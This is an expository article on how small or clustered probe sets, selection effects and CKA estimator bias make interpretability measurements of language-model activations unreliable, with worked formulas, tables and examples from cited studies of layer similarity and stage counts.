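# How small probe sets make interpretability numbers fragile

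## What is a probe set, and why can thousands of tokens be a small sample?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained machine learning models. With language models, much of this work is measurement. Researchers run a set of texts, called the probe set, through the model, record the numbers it computes internally, and reduce them to one figure, such as how many internal features are active at a time or how similar two layers are. A probe set can be anything from a few dozen prompts to several million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The figure depends on the probe set, sometimes slightly and sometimes a great deal.

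Readers often see the figure without being told this. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers often publish explanations of models without reporting any measure of stability or uncertainty.

### From text to a matrix of activations

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The model, nearly always a transformer, then looks up a vector of *d* numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments that need little compute, *d* is 768. Larger models use several thousand.

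This vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Inside a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as a recursion in which the activations at layer *l* are a fixed function of the activations at layer *l* − 1.

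To take a measurement, a researcher picks a layer and stacks its activations into a matrix with one row per token and one column per dimension. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses this layout. Each text adds a row for every token, so the number of rows grows quickly. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) had GPT-2 small continue 45 short prompts for 60 tokens each and recorded the last layer's activations. This gave a matrix of 2,700 rows and 768 columns, so 45 prompts produced about two million numbers.

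A formula then turns the matrix into a summary number. Three kinds come up constantly:

- Sparsity is usually L0, the average number of non-zero features per token when a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, processes the matrix.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two matrices, for instance from two layers, arrange the same tokens.
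- Variance explained is the share of the spread in the activations that a chosen set of directions reproduces.

All three formulas treat the rows as interchangeable, so shuffling the tokens (in the same way for both matrices, in the case of CKA) doesn't change the result. The formulas therefore don't account for whether 2,700 rows came from 2,700 texts or from 45.

A probe set is easy to confuse with the data for a probing classifier, which is a small model trained to predict a label, such as the tense of a verb, from another model's activations. Unlike that data, a probe set needs no labels, though much of the statistics is the same. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that the common datasets for probing classifiers ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000.

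### The quantity meant and the estimate

Suppose a paper reports an L0 of 60 for some SAE. That figure presumably refers to the average over English web text, or over whatever the model saw in training. This average is a property of the model on a population of text, and nobody can compute it exactly, so the paper reports an estimate from the texts in its probe set. In the standard statistical terms, which Joshi and colleagues use, the estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same distinction to benchmark scores by treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions.

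The only randomness is in which texts end up in the probe set. The model's weights are fixed, and the same text gives the same activations every time, apart from rounding.

The sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the population value that arises because the probe set is only a sample. Across many probe sets of the same size, the average error is the bias, and the variance measures how widely the estimates spread around their own average. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance.

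L0 is a simple case because it is an average. If the tokens are drawn at random, the estimate is unbiased. If they are also independent, its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is the standard deviation across tokens divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. Quadrupling the number of tokens therefore halves the standard error.

Numbers based on the covariance of the activations are harder to estimate. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and its variance is spread perfectly evenly, so that each direction explains 0.1% of it. If we draw 100 independent tokens and find the direction that explains the most variance in that sample, then by random matrix theory, that direction's share will be about (1 + √(1000/100))² / 1000, or 1.7%, which is seventeen times the true value. A second team that repeats the measurement with another 100 tokens will also get roughly 1.7%,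 and may well mistake the agreement for confirmation.

Not every number from a small probe set is fragile. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) estimates the effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions that matter) of the change that alignment training makes to a model's activations. As the sample grew from 50 to 100 to 200 texts, the estimate levelled off well below the maximum that the sample size allows, so the small sample probably didn't determine it. The paper's bootstrap estimates, computed on samples redrawn with replacement from the original 200 texts, do have a mild bias. They centred at or below the original value because a redrawn sample contains only about 63% of the distinct texts.

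### Tokens from one document are not separate observations

The √*n* rule applies only to independent observations, and tokens in a document are far from independent. They share an author, a topic and a language, and attention carries information from each position to later ones. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) took samples from the Pile, a large public text collection, and projected each token's activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Unrelated vectors would also account for some of the variance, since any 500 directions cover a fair part of the space, so the 80% can't be used directly in a sample-size formula. But it is consistent with how prose usually works, where earlier sentences establish most of what a sentence is about.

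Words also tend to cluster within texts, which linguists call burstiness. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) cites a finding by Church from 2000 that if a topical word has probability *p* of appearing in a text, the probability that it appears twice is about *p*/2, where independent draws would give *p*². If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of the word appearing twice is about one in two thousand instead of one in a million.

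In the extreme case, repeated tokens add no information. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counts, for each token in 100 long documents, how often layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correct one another. The token "Jul" occurs 100 times, with an average count of 14.00 and a standard error of 0.00. The likely reason is that Llama's chat template puts the same date line at the top of every conversation. A token's activations in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it, so identical openings always produce identical activations, and the 100 occurrences amount to a single observation.

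In most text, tokens fall between fully independent and exact copies of each other, and survey statisticians have a formula for such cases. They needed it because pupils in the same classroom resemble each other more than pupils drawn from all over the country. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of total variation that lies between groups, which here are documents. An ICC of 0 means that two tokens from the same document are no more alike than two from different documents, and an ICC of 1 means that all tokens in a document give the same value.

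Let there be *b* documents of *m* tokens each, so *n* = *bm*, and let σ² be the variance of the measured value across tokens. Within a document, the *m* tokens contribute *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of size ICC × σ². Adding these up over the documents and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the overall average:

σ²/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC]

The term in brackets is the design effect, which *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) credits to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate.

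Now take a probe set of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, each from a different document. That is 32,768 tokens, which sounds like plenty. Assume an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 511 × 0.05 = 26.55, and 32,768 / 26.55 is about 1,230. The ICC in this example is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| ICC | Design effect | Effective number of tokens | Error bars too narrow by a factor of |
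| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.11 | about 5,360 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 26.55 | about 1,230 | 5.2 |
| 0.20 | 103.2 | about 320 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 512 | 64 | 22.6 |

Making documents longer barely helps, because the effective number of tokens per document approaches 1/ICC as *m* grows. At an ICC of 0.05, each document counts as at most 20 independent tokens, and 64 documents count as at most 1,280. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methods guide, puts typical ICCs in its field between 0.01 and 0.10. It likewise advises that the number of groups in a trial usually matters more than the number of people in each.

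The same 32,768 tokens taken as 1,024 sequences of 32 would be equivalent to about 12,850 independent tokens at the same ICC. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of short sequences, because tokens close together are usually more alike than tokens far apart, so the ICC would probably be higher. Shortening the sequences also changes the population being sampled, as well as the precision, because short sequences contain only early positions. Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises steadily with position in the text.

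Noonan measured the effect on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles, using a score that a named-entity recognizer (a model that marks names in text) gives to each sentence. The task was to estimate the score below which a given share of the sentences falls. When Noonan drew about 1,000 sentences independently, the effective sample size was about 1,000. When he drew whole documents until he had about 1,000 sentences, the same sentences and scores gave an effective sample size of 217 for the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. "A dataset does not have one effective sample size," Noonan writes, and there's no reason to expect a probe set to have the same one for L0, CKA and variance explained. Strictly, the formula above applies only to averages. For other numbers, the practical substitute is a bootstrap that redraws whole documents.

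Miller's figures for benchmarks vary just as much. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error is 3.05 times the naive one when it accounts for questions sharing a passage. Information scales with the inverse square of the standard error, so the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction raises the standard error by only 10%. The dependence between questions can therefore be nearly harmless, but one has to measure it to know.

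Korun tested GPT-2 small on 45 prompts, in three groups of 15 meant to provoke different kinds of error: nearly empty openings, ambiguous sentences, and obscure technical phrases. One measure was how close an activation lies to the nearest of a set of cluster centres. Korun ran the experiment 20 times and tested whether this measure differed between the ambiguous and technical prompts. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 80% of the runs when each of the roughly 900 tokens per group counted as an observation, but in only 5% of the runs when each prompt did, which is the rate expected by chance if the groups did not differ.

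A small probe set can also miss a real effect. The activation vectors were shortest for the technical prompts in 19 of the 20 runs, which looks like a real effect, but the test by prompt showed a significant difference from the near-empty prompts in only 4 runs. Fifteen prompts were too few to detect the difference reliably, however many tokens each one produced.

Some researchers already choose the unit carefully. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and everything the model generated from them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

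More tokens per document do help when the documents are short. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) studies scores meant to detect whether a document was in the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model. It estimates that noise from the limited number of tokens makes up 45% of the variance for short Wikipedia and StackExchange texts, but 9% for scientific papers. For papers, the score's ability to distinguish training documents from others (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.587 with 16 tokens to 0.726 with 4,096. Using the rest of each paper added 0.003.

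### Rare events go missing

Even a few thousand fully independent tokens can be too few, because much of what interests interpretability researchers happens rarely. Suppose an SAE feature fires on one token in 10,000. The chance that it never fires in 2,048 independent tokens is (1 − 1/10,000)^2,048, or about 81%, and its estimated frequency is then zero. In the other 19% of cases, the estimate is at least 1 in 2,048, almost five times the true frequency. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many probe sets, but no single probe set of this size can give the true frequency.

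*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points and reports how often their features fire. Features that reappeared across runs fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and the others fired on 0.18%. At 0.18%, a sample of 2,048 tokens would contain between three and four firings on average. That is enough to notice the feature, but the standard error of its estimated frequency would be about half the frequency itself.

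Burstiness makes rare features even easier to miss. Suppose the one-in-10,000 feature responds to some topic and always fires five times in a document where it fires at all. It then has about a 1% chance of firing in a 512-token document. With four such documents, or 2,048 tokens, the chance of missing it is 96%. With 64 documents, the chance is about 52%, compared with 4% if tokens were independent.

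According to *From Input to Output* (2026), the public feature pages for Gemma-2-2B on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, draw on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. In those 4.7 million tokens, a feature that fires on one in 10,000 tokens would fire about 470 times. But a probe set of 2,048 tokens can contain at most 0.8% of the model's vocabulary, so features that respond only to the missing tokens cannot fire.

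### Choosing and measuring on the same texts

Researchers usually test many candidates, such as every layer, several thresholds, or all the features in a dictionary, and report the one with the best score. If they use the same texts to choose the candidate and to calculate its reported score, that score comes out too high because it is partly due to luck.

If a probing classifier would be right 80% of the time at each of twelve layers given unlimited test data, each layer's score on 200 test texts has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors in the twelve scores were independent, the highest score would average 4.6 points above 80%. But the classifiers are tested on the same texts and make many of the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors in their scores, the excess drops to about 1.5 points.

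*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports results in line with this. It tests twelve layers per model, and the best layer's accuracy exceeds that of a layer chosen on separate data by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This inflation can therefore be small enough to ignore for language models with a dozen candidate layers. It was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which looks at models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the peak score there by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. The claim that a middle layer beats the output layer was an artefact of the selection in 9 of the 36 cases and survived in 11.

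Both the best-scoring layer and its score are uncertain. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) warns that picking the layer by test score biases the result upward. It repeated a selection that avoids this bias on 50 different splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 scored best 16 times, layer 29 13 times and layer 33 8 times. A paper that used only one split could have named any of these as the layer where the information is located.

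Searching through features is much riskier than searching through layers because there are so many more features. If their errors are independent, the best of 16,000 useless features will score about four standard errors above its true value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis appeared to find meaningful brain activity in a dead fish. It gives a similar demonstration using a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. On 300 film-review sentences, a search over every combination of layer and principal component (the directions of greatest variance) still finds some that correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5% level. Here a standard correction for the number of comparisons would remove the problem.

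The general remedy is to divide the data. *Legible Failures* (2026) splits the 600 trials in each run into thirds. It fits the classifier on the first third, chooses the layer on the second, and computes every published number on the last, which played no part in fitting or choosing. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step, and the separation is only partial if texts from one document end up in different thirds.

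### Four reasons for a different number

A second team can measure the same thing and get a different number for at least four reasons, and more data fixes only some of them.

The team may have used fewer texts. The population is the same, but the sampling error is larger, and if the estimator has a bias that depends on sample size, the result will also shift in a predictable direction. Using more texts will bring the two results together.

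It may have used different texts, such as code instead of news, or long documents instead of short ones. Both numbers can then be correct, each for its own population, and a million more tokens of each kind will only make the difference clearer.

The second team may use a different tokenizer, and usually does if it studies another model. The same paragraph then becomes a different number of rows with different boundaries, so every per-token average means something different. Small mistakes in preparing the tokens also matter. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that inserted the beginning-of-text marker twice for one Mistral model. With the extra marker, a probing classifier scored 0.534, where guessing would score 0.5. Removing the extra marker changed both the score and the layer the procedure selected.

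Finally, the estimator may differ even when the activations are identical. Ordinary CKA and its debiased version can give very different values when *n* is small, although both are meant to measure the similarity of the same two layers. Méloux and colleagues separate this kind of instability from the kind that comes from the data by redrawing the inputs with the method fixed, then changing the method with the inputs fixed.

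## What does CKA measure, and can it count a model's stages?

Researchers use CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, to compare models with each other, models with brains, and the layers of one model. Comparing layers can lead to a claim that a model works in three or four stages, where a stage is a run of neighbouring layers with similar representations. Small samples bias ordinary CKA upwards, and statisticians have had a correction for more than a decade. Counting stages has other problems that neither the correction nor more text fixes.

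### From two layers to one score

CKA starts with a matrix of one layer's activations for *n* tokens, with one row per token, and centers it by subtracting each column's mean. Multiplying the centered matrix by its transpose gives the Gram matrix, an *n* × *n* table. The entry for tokens *i* and *j* is the inner product of their centered activations, which is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. The table's size depends only on the number of tokens, so CKA can compare a layer of 768 dimensions with one of 4,096.

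If *K* and *L* are the centered Gram matrices of two layers, linear CKA is

Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and it never falls below 0. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching some dimensions more than others changes it.

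Suppose a one-dimensional layer places three tokens at −1, 0 and 1, and another places them at −1, 1 and 0. The products of matching entries in the two layers' similarity tables sum to 1, and the squared entries in each table sum to 4, so CKA is 1/√(4 × 4) = 1/4. When each layer has one dimension, CKA is the squared correlation, which here is 0.5².

### What unrelated layers score

The same three tokens show the bias. If the second layer places them at −1, 0 and 1 in a random order, two of the six possible orders give a squared correlation of 1 and the other four give 1/4. The average is 0.5 even though the layers are unrelated, because squaring stops negative correlations from cancelling positive ones.

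Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all random pairings for any two layers. To derive it, note that every row of a centered Gram matrix sums to zero. The off-diagonal entries therefore sum to minus the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal. Now shuffle the tokens of *L*. Each diagonal entry of *K* meets a diagonal entry of *L* that averages tr(*L*)/*n*, and each off-diagonal entry of *K* meets one that averages −tr(*L*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)). The expected numerator is

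tr(*K*)tr(*L*)/*n* + tr(*K*)tr(*L*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) = tr(*K*)tr(*L*)/(*n* − 1)

Shuffling doesn't change the denominator. tr(*K*)/√(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ²) is the square root of the sample's participation ratio (PR), which is the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. PR measures how many dimensions carry the variance. The average score is therefore √(PR(*K*) × PR(*L*))/(*n* − 1). In the three-token example both participation ratios are 1, so the average is 1/2, as before.

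The sample's participation ratio itself depends on the sample size, because *n* centered points span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. For Gaussian data with a true participation ratio of *P*, the sample value is about *nP*/(*n* + *P*). Substituting this for both layers gives the score to expect from unrelated data:

√(*P*ₓ*P*ᵧ / ((*n* + *P*ₓ)(*n* + *P*ᵧ)))

With a *P* of 4,096 for both layers, 500 inputs give about 0.89 and 40,960 inputs give about 0.09. The score falls quickly when the variance is less spread out:

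| Inputs | *P* = 4,096 | *P* = 500 | *P* = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The approximation assumes that the rows are independent and roughly Gaussian, without a few enormous ones, and that the two layers are unrelated. The exact version doesn't need these assumptions, but it only describes shuffled data.

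Real activations have a much lower *P* than their number of dimensions because a few directions carry much of the variance. If one direction carries half of the variance, *P* can't exceed 4, however wide the layer is. A chance level of 0.89 is therefore an extreme for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and many real layers will have one close to zero. But a low *P* can also be a problem, because a few tokens may be responsible for it.

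### Removing the bias

The bias comes from comparing each token with itself. Diagonal entries of a Gram matrix are squared lengths and can't be negative, so any two tables agree there to some extent. The usual correction, which Song and colleagues published in 2012, sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centering for the missing entries. For uncentered Gram matrices with empty diagonals, *K̃* and *L̃*, whose *i*-th rows sum to *k*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ, it replaces the numerator of CKA with

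[Σ *K̃*ᵢⱼ*L̃*ᵢⱼ + (Σ*k*ᵢ)(Σ*l*ᵢ)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2Σ*k*ᵢ*l*ᵢ/(*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

and treats the two terms in the denominator the same way. This is debiased CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over random pairings is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/(*n*(*n* − 3))), or about 0.003 for 500 inputs. Individual scores can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a fixed 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. They describe this as driving the score to its maximum, which in this set-up is about 0.71, according to an approximation they quote that nearly matches the one above. The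 score starts at about 0.07 with 10 columns. To get close to 1, both matrices need far more columns than rows.

They then compared the layers of two image-recognition networks with recordings from people looking at the same pictures. The recordings were fMRI scans for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, for 1,854. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in the same way even after they shuffled the recordings so that each image had the wrong brain response, so the rise by itself doesn't show where the networks resemble the brain. CKA was slightly higher for the correctly matched recordings than for the shuffled ones with fMRI, and no higher with MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data, slightly positive for the real fMRI data, and showed no alignment for the real MEG data.

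Debiasing doesn't help with tokens that share a document. In the extreme case of an ICC of 1, with 64 documents of 512 tokens and a *P* of 50, two layers that arrange the documents in unrelated ways will score about 0.44, as they would on 64 tokens. The formula for 32,768 independent tokens gives 0.0015. The debiased estimator leaves out each token's comparison with itself but keeps its comparisons with 511 identical copies. The effect will be smaller in real documents, but taking one token per document avoids it.

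### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Shuffling can also correct scores that have no correction formula. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shuffles one model's inputs, typically 200 times, and recomputes the score each time. It sets a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and the real score combined. It then rescales the real score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if *s* is below τ. If τ is 0.89, a raw CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.09.

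Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which adds the selection problem from the previous section. Gröger and colleagues handle this by applying the same shuffle to all layers and recomputing the maximum. In their simulations of pure noise, the uncalibrated maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left the score somewhat inflated.

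They used the method to test the hypothesis in their title, that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. On 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods, but that there is little evidence they converge on the overall geometry.

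Shi and colleagues dispute how much of the change reflects the models themselves. The chance level of CKA is highest for the layers with the highest participation ratio, so those layers can set the threshold even if the best real match lies elsewhere. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from properties of the individual models. When they instead calibrated at fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at its end, the trend kept its sign. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges, and the choice of how to calibrate can reverse a result.

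### Too few units make similarity look too low

Neuroscientists record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area, and this causes the opposite error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA then underestimates the true value by a factor of roughly

1 / √((1 + (*P*ₓ − 1)/*Q*ₓ)(1 + (*P*ᵧ − 1)/*Q*ᵧ))

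where *Q* is the number of recorded units in each system. In one of their simulations, two populations have identical geometry, so the true CKA is 1. With a *P* of 300 and 200 recorded neurons from each, the formula gives 0.40, and adding more images doesn't raise it.

The cause is again self-comparison. CKA's denominator compares each population of neurons with itself, so it includes terms that pair a recorded neuron with itself, and these inflate it. The numerator compares two separate sets of neurons and stays unbiased. Chun and colleagues' estimator drops the terms that pair a neuron or an input with itself. They note that this makes the individual estimates in the numerator and denominator unbiased, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally still biased. In their tests, the remaining error was much smaller.

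*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) uses random matrix theory to explain the same underestimate. With few neurons, the main directions of variation in the sample are misaligned with those of the full population, and the weaker directions can't be distinguished from noise. The paper's correction assumes that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, estimates the exponent from the sample, and uses it to estimate the similarity of the full populations. This correction can recover only the leading directions.

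A researcher can record every dimension of a language model's layer, so this error mostly affects comparisons with brains. It also arises if someone keeps only a random subset of dimensions to save memory.

### Reading stages off a heatmap

To look for stages, researchers compute CKA between every pair of layers in a model and colour the resulting table. In this heatmap, a run of similar layers shows up as a bright square on the diagonal. There are several ways to turn the picture into a count. One can judge the squares by eye, or start a new stage whenever the similarity to the current stage's first layer drops below a threshold. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, use a transition score, which is the distance between adjacent rows of the heatmap:

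δ(*l*) = √(Σⱼ (*M*ₗ₊₁,ⱼ − *M*ₗ,ⱼ)²)

Here *M*ₗ,ⱼ is the CKA between layers *l* and *j*. A large peak means the next layer relates to the whole model differently from the previous layer, and it is treated as a boundary between stages.

All of these rules can find stages in a model that has none. For example, if a 32-layer model's representations change at a constant rate, CKA might be 1 − 0.02d for two layers that are d layers apart. A threshold of 0.9 divides this model into six stages, 0.8 into three, and 0.7 into two. The transition score does better because it is 0.11 at every layer, with no peaks. With sampling noise, however, some scores will be higher than others, and a rule that marks the highest few as boundaries will always find some.

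The bias of ordinary CKA also affects the stage count. If two layers have a true similarity of *c* and the same participation ratio *P*, ordinary CKA on *n* inputs gives about (*c* + *P*/*n*)/(1 + *P*/*n*). With *c* = 0.5 and *P* = 500, this is 0.75 for 500 inputs and 0.55 for 5,000. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore put the two layers in one stage with the smaller sample and in separate stages with the larger one. The inflation also grows with *P*. On 500 inputs, two unrelated layers score 0.67 if their *P* is 1,000 and 0.09 if it is 50, so a run of high-dimensional layers can look like a block because of the bias alone.

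### A few images that created the blocks

Even with debiasing and a large sample, a block may not describe the data as a whole. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied the large bright squares in heatmaps of very deep or wide image-recognition networks. They used the debiased estimator and the full test set for each task, so the bias described above did not cause the blocks.

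Within a block, the layers shared a single principal component that explained most of their variance. When one component dominates like this, CKA is approximately the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small group of images had values on the shared component orders of magnitude above the median. In one trained network, these dominant datapoints were images with blue backgrounds, while in another with the same architecture but a different random initialization, they were images with white backgrounds.

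They tested the explanation by removing the most dominant images. Removing the top 10% made the block disappear in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing the top 1% was enough. They also filled images with the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel, and these activated the block's layers even more strongly than the originals.

A few inputs can decide the score. Suppose that in two layers, the same ten of 1,000 tokens have activations of length 50 that all point the same way. The other 990 have length 1, and the two layers arrange them in unrelated ways. The ten tokens then account for about 96% of the variance, and CKA is above 0.99. If they are removed, CKA drops to chance. Doubling the sample doesn't change this, because it also doubles the number of dominant tokens. Language models also have a few tokens with extremely large activation values, known as massive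 activations.

Nguyen and colleagues don't regard the blocks as noise, since background colour is a real property of the images and the networks respond to it. But the blocks give little information about how the layers treat the other 90%, and they seem unnecessary for accuracy. When the researchers penalised the dominant component during training, the blocks vanished and accuracy did not fall. The patterns also depended on the probe set. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, showed similar blocks on a comparable set of photographs but very different patterns on medical images.

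### What recent stage claims rest on

Four studies of language models show how much the methods vary. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *TextNCA*, built a small experimental language model and drew its heatmap. Goel and colleagues wanted to know which layers of a large model are most useful to a small draft model that guesses the large model's next tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, needed to choose which layers to search for concepts. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, intervened on the layers instead of comparing them.

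| Study | Models | Inputs | How it set boundaries | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mittal and colleagues | One model with 30 million parameters | 2,048 Wikipedia tokens | Reading a CKA heatmap by eye | Three regimes |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | 200 chatbot conversations, averaged into 32 rows | Peaks in the transition score | Several compartments in Qwen; only the first and last layers stand apart in Llama |
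| Gong and colleagues | Five models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | The vocabulary for CKA, held-out text for the rest | Judgement, from CKA and four other diagnostics | One middle band per model |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models | One million tokens of the Pile | Deleting and swapping layers, plus other signatures | Four stages with fuzzy boundaries |

TextNCA is a useful check on CKA because its three stages are built in. Attention reaches back 8 tokens in the first stage, 32 in the second and 128 in the third. Each stage has its own weights, which the model applies four times before moving on, so the true boundaries come after steps 4 and 8. In the heatmap, only the first and last of the 12 steps stand out strongly, and steps 4 to 9 form one cluster in which every pair has a CKA above 0.85. Both true boundaries lie inside that cluster, so the heatmap's three regimes match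 the model's three stages in number but not in position.

Other measurements on the same model detect functional differences between the built-in stages that CKA missed. A probing classifier for a text's topic is most accurate in the second stage, at 81.7%, and next-token prediction error falls sharply only in the third.

Mittal and colleagues also report a floor of about 0.20 for random pairs. Few heatmaps include such a floor. The formula above gives 0.20 for 2,048 tokens if *P* is 512, and the model's parameter counts imply a width of about 512, so the floor matches pure noise spread over the full width. Shuffling the model's real activations would probably give a lower floor. The cluster lies far above either floor, so the sample size doesn't explain it.

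The sample is a bigger concern in the study by Goel and colleagues. They keep the 30% of tokens at which the model is least certain what comes next, cut the sequences into blocks of 32, and average across blocks and conversations. They then compute ordinary CKA on the remaining 32 rows per layer. With that many rows, unrelated layers would score about 0.5 if their *P* were 32, and more than 0.75 if it were 100. Averaging reduces the noise in each row but removes most of what distinguishes one conversation from another, so the boundaries may describe something other than how the layers represent texts.

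Their practical results give the boundaries little support. One of their methods chooses layers by how much information they carry, and another adds the transition score to pick layers from different compartments. When the methods chose three layers, the one with the transition score did slightly worse in all eight settings they tested, four for each model. In one Qwen setting, the large model accepted an average of 4.24 of the draft model's tokens per step with the transition score and 4.29 without it. Using the boundaries to choose layers didn't help in these tests, though that doesn't prove the boundaries wrong.

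Gong and colleagues don't sample texts for their heatmaps. They use the Jacobian lens, which translates an intermediate activation into words and comes with a claim about three regions of layers. Each row of the matrices they compare with CKA stands for a vocabulary token and contains the lens's direction for that token at that layer. Texts affect the heatmaps only through the average that defines the lens. They combine the heatmap with four measurements on ordinary text, such as how well the lens predicts the next token, to choose a band of layers for each model. The band runs from layer 4 to 29 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and from layer 34 to 75 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, so it starts an eighth of the way into the smaller model and more than two-fifths of the way into the larger.

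No formula produces these numbers, and another team could well choose different ones. Gong and colleagues fixed the bands before they looked at the results of their main experiment, so they could not have tuned the bands to those results. The width of a band still affects the results, because they count a concept as found if it ranks among the top ten at any layer in the band.

Interventions provide a different kind of evidence by showing how the output changes when a layer is missing. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage. Swapping the last two layers did severe damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

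By themselves, these results mostly separate the ends of a model from its middle. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported an earlier deletion test in which only the first layer was crucial and deleting any other had a nearly imperceptible effect. Lad and colleagues use other evidence to divide the middle into two stages. About halfway through, the activations start to resemble the final prediction, and neurons that promote particular next tokens become common. They call the four stages a hypothesis and say that several can occur at the same time. A million tokens is plenty for averages like these, so the uncertainty about whether there are four stages comes more from how one defines a stage than from the sample size.

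### A test for a stage count

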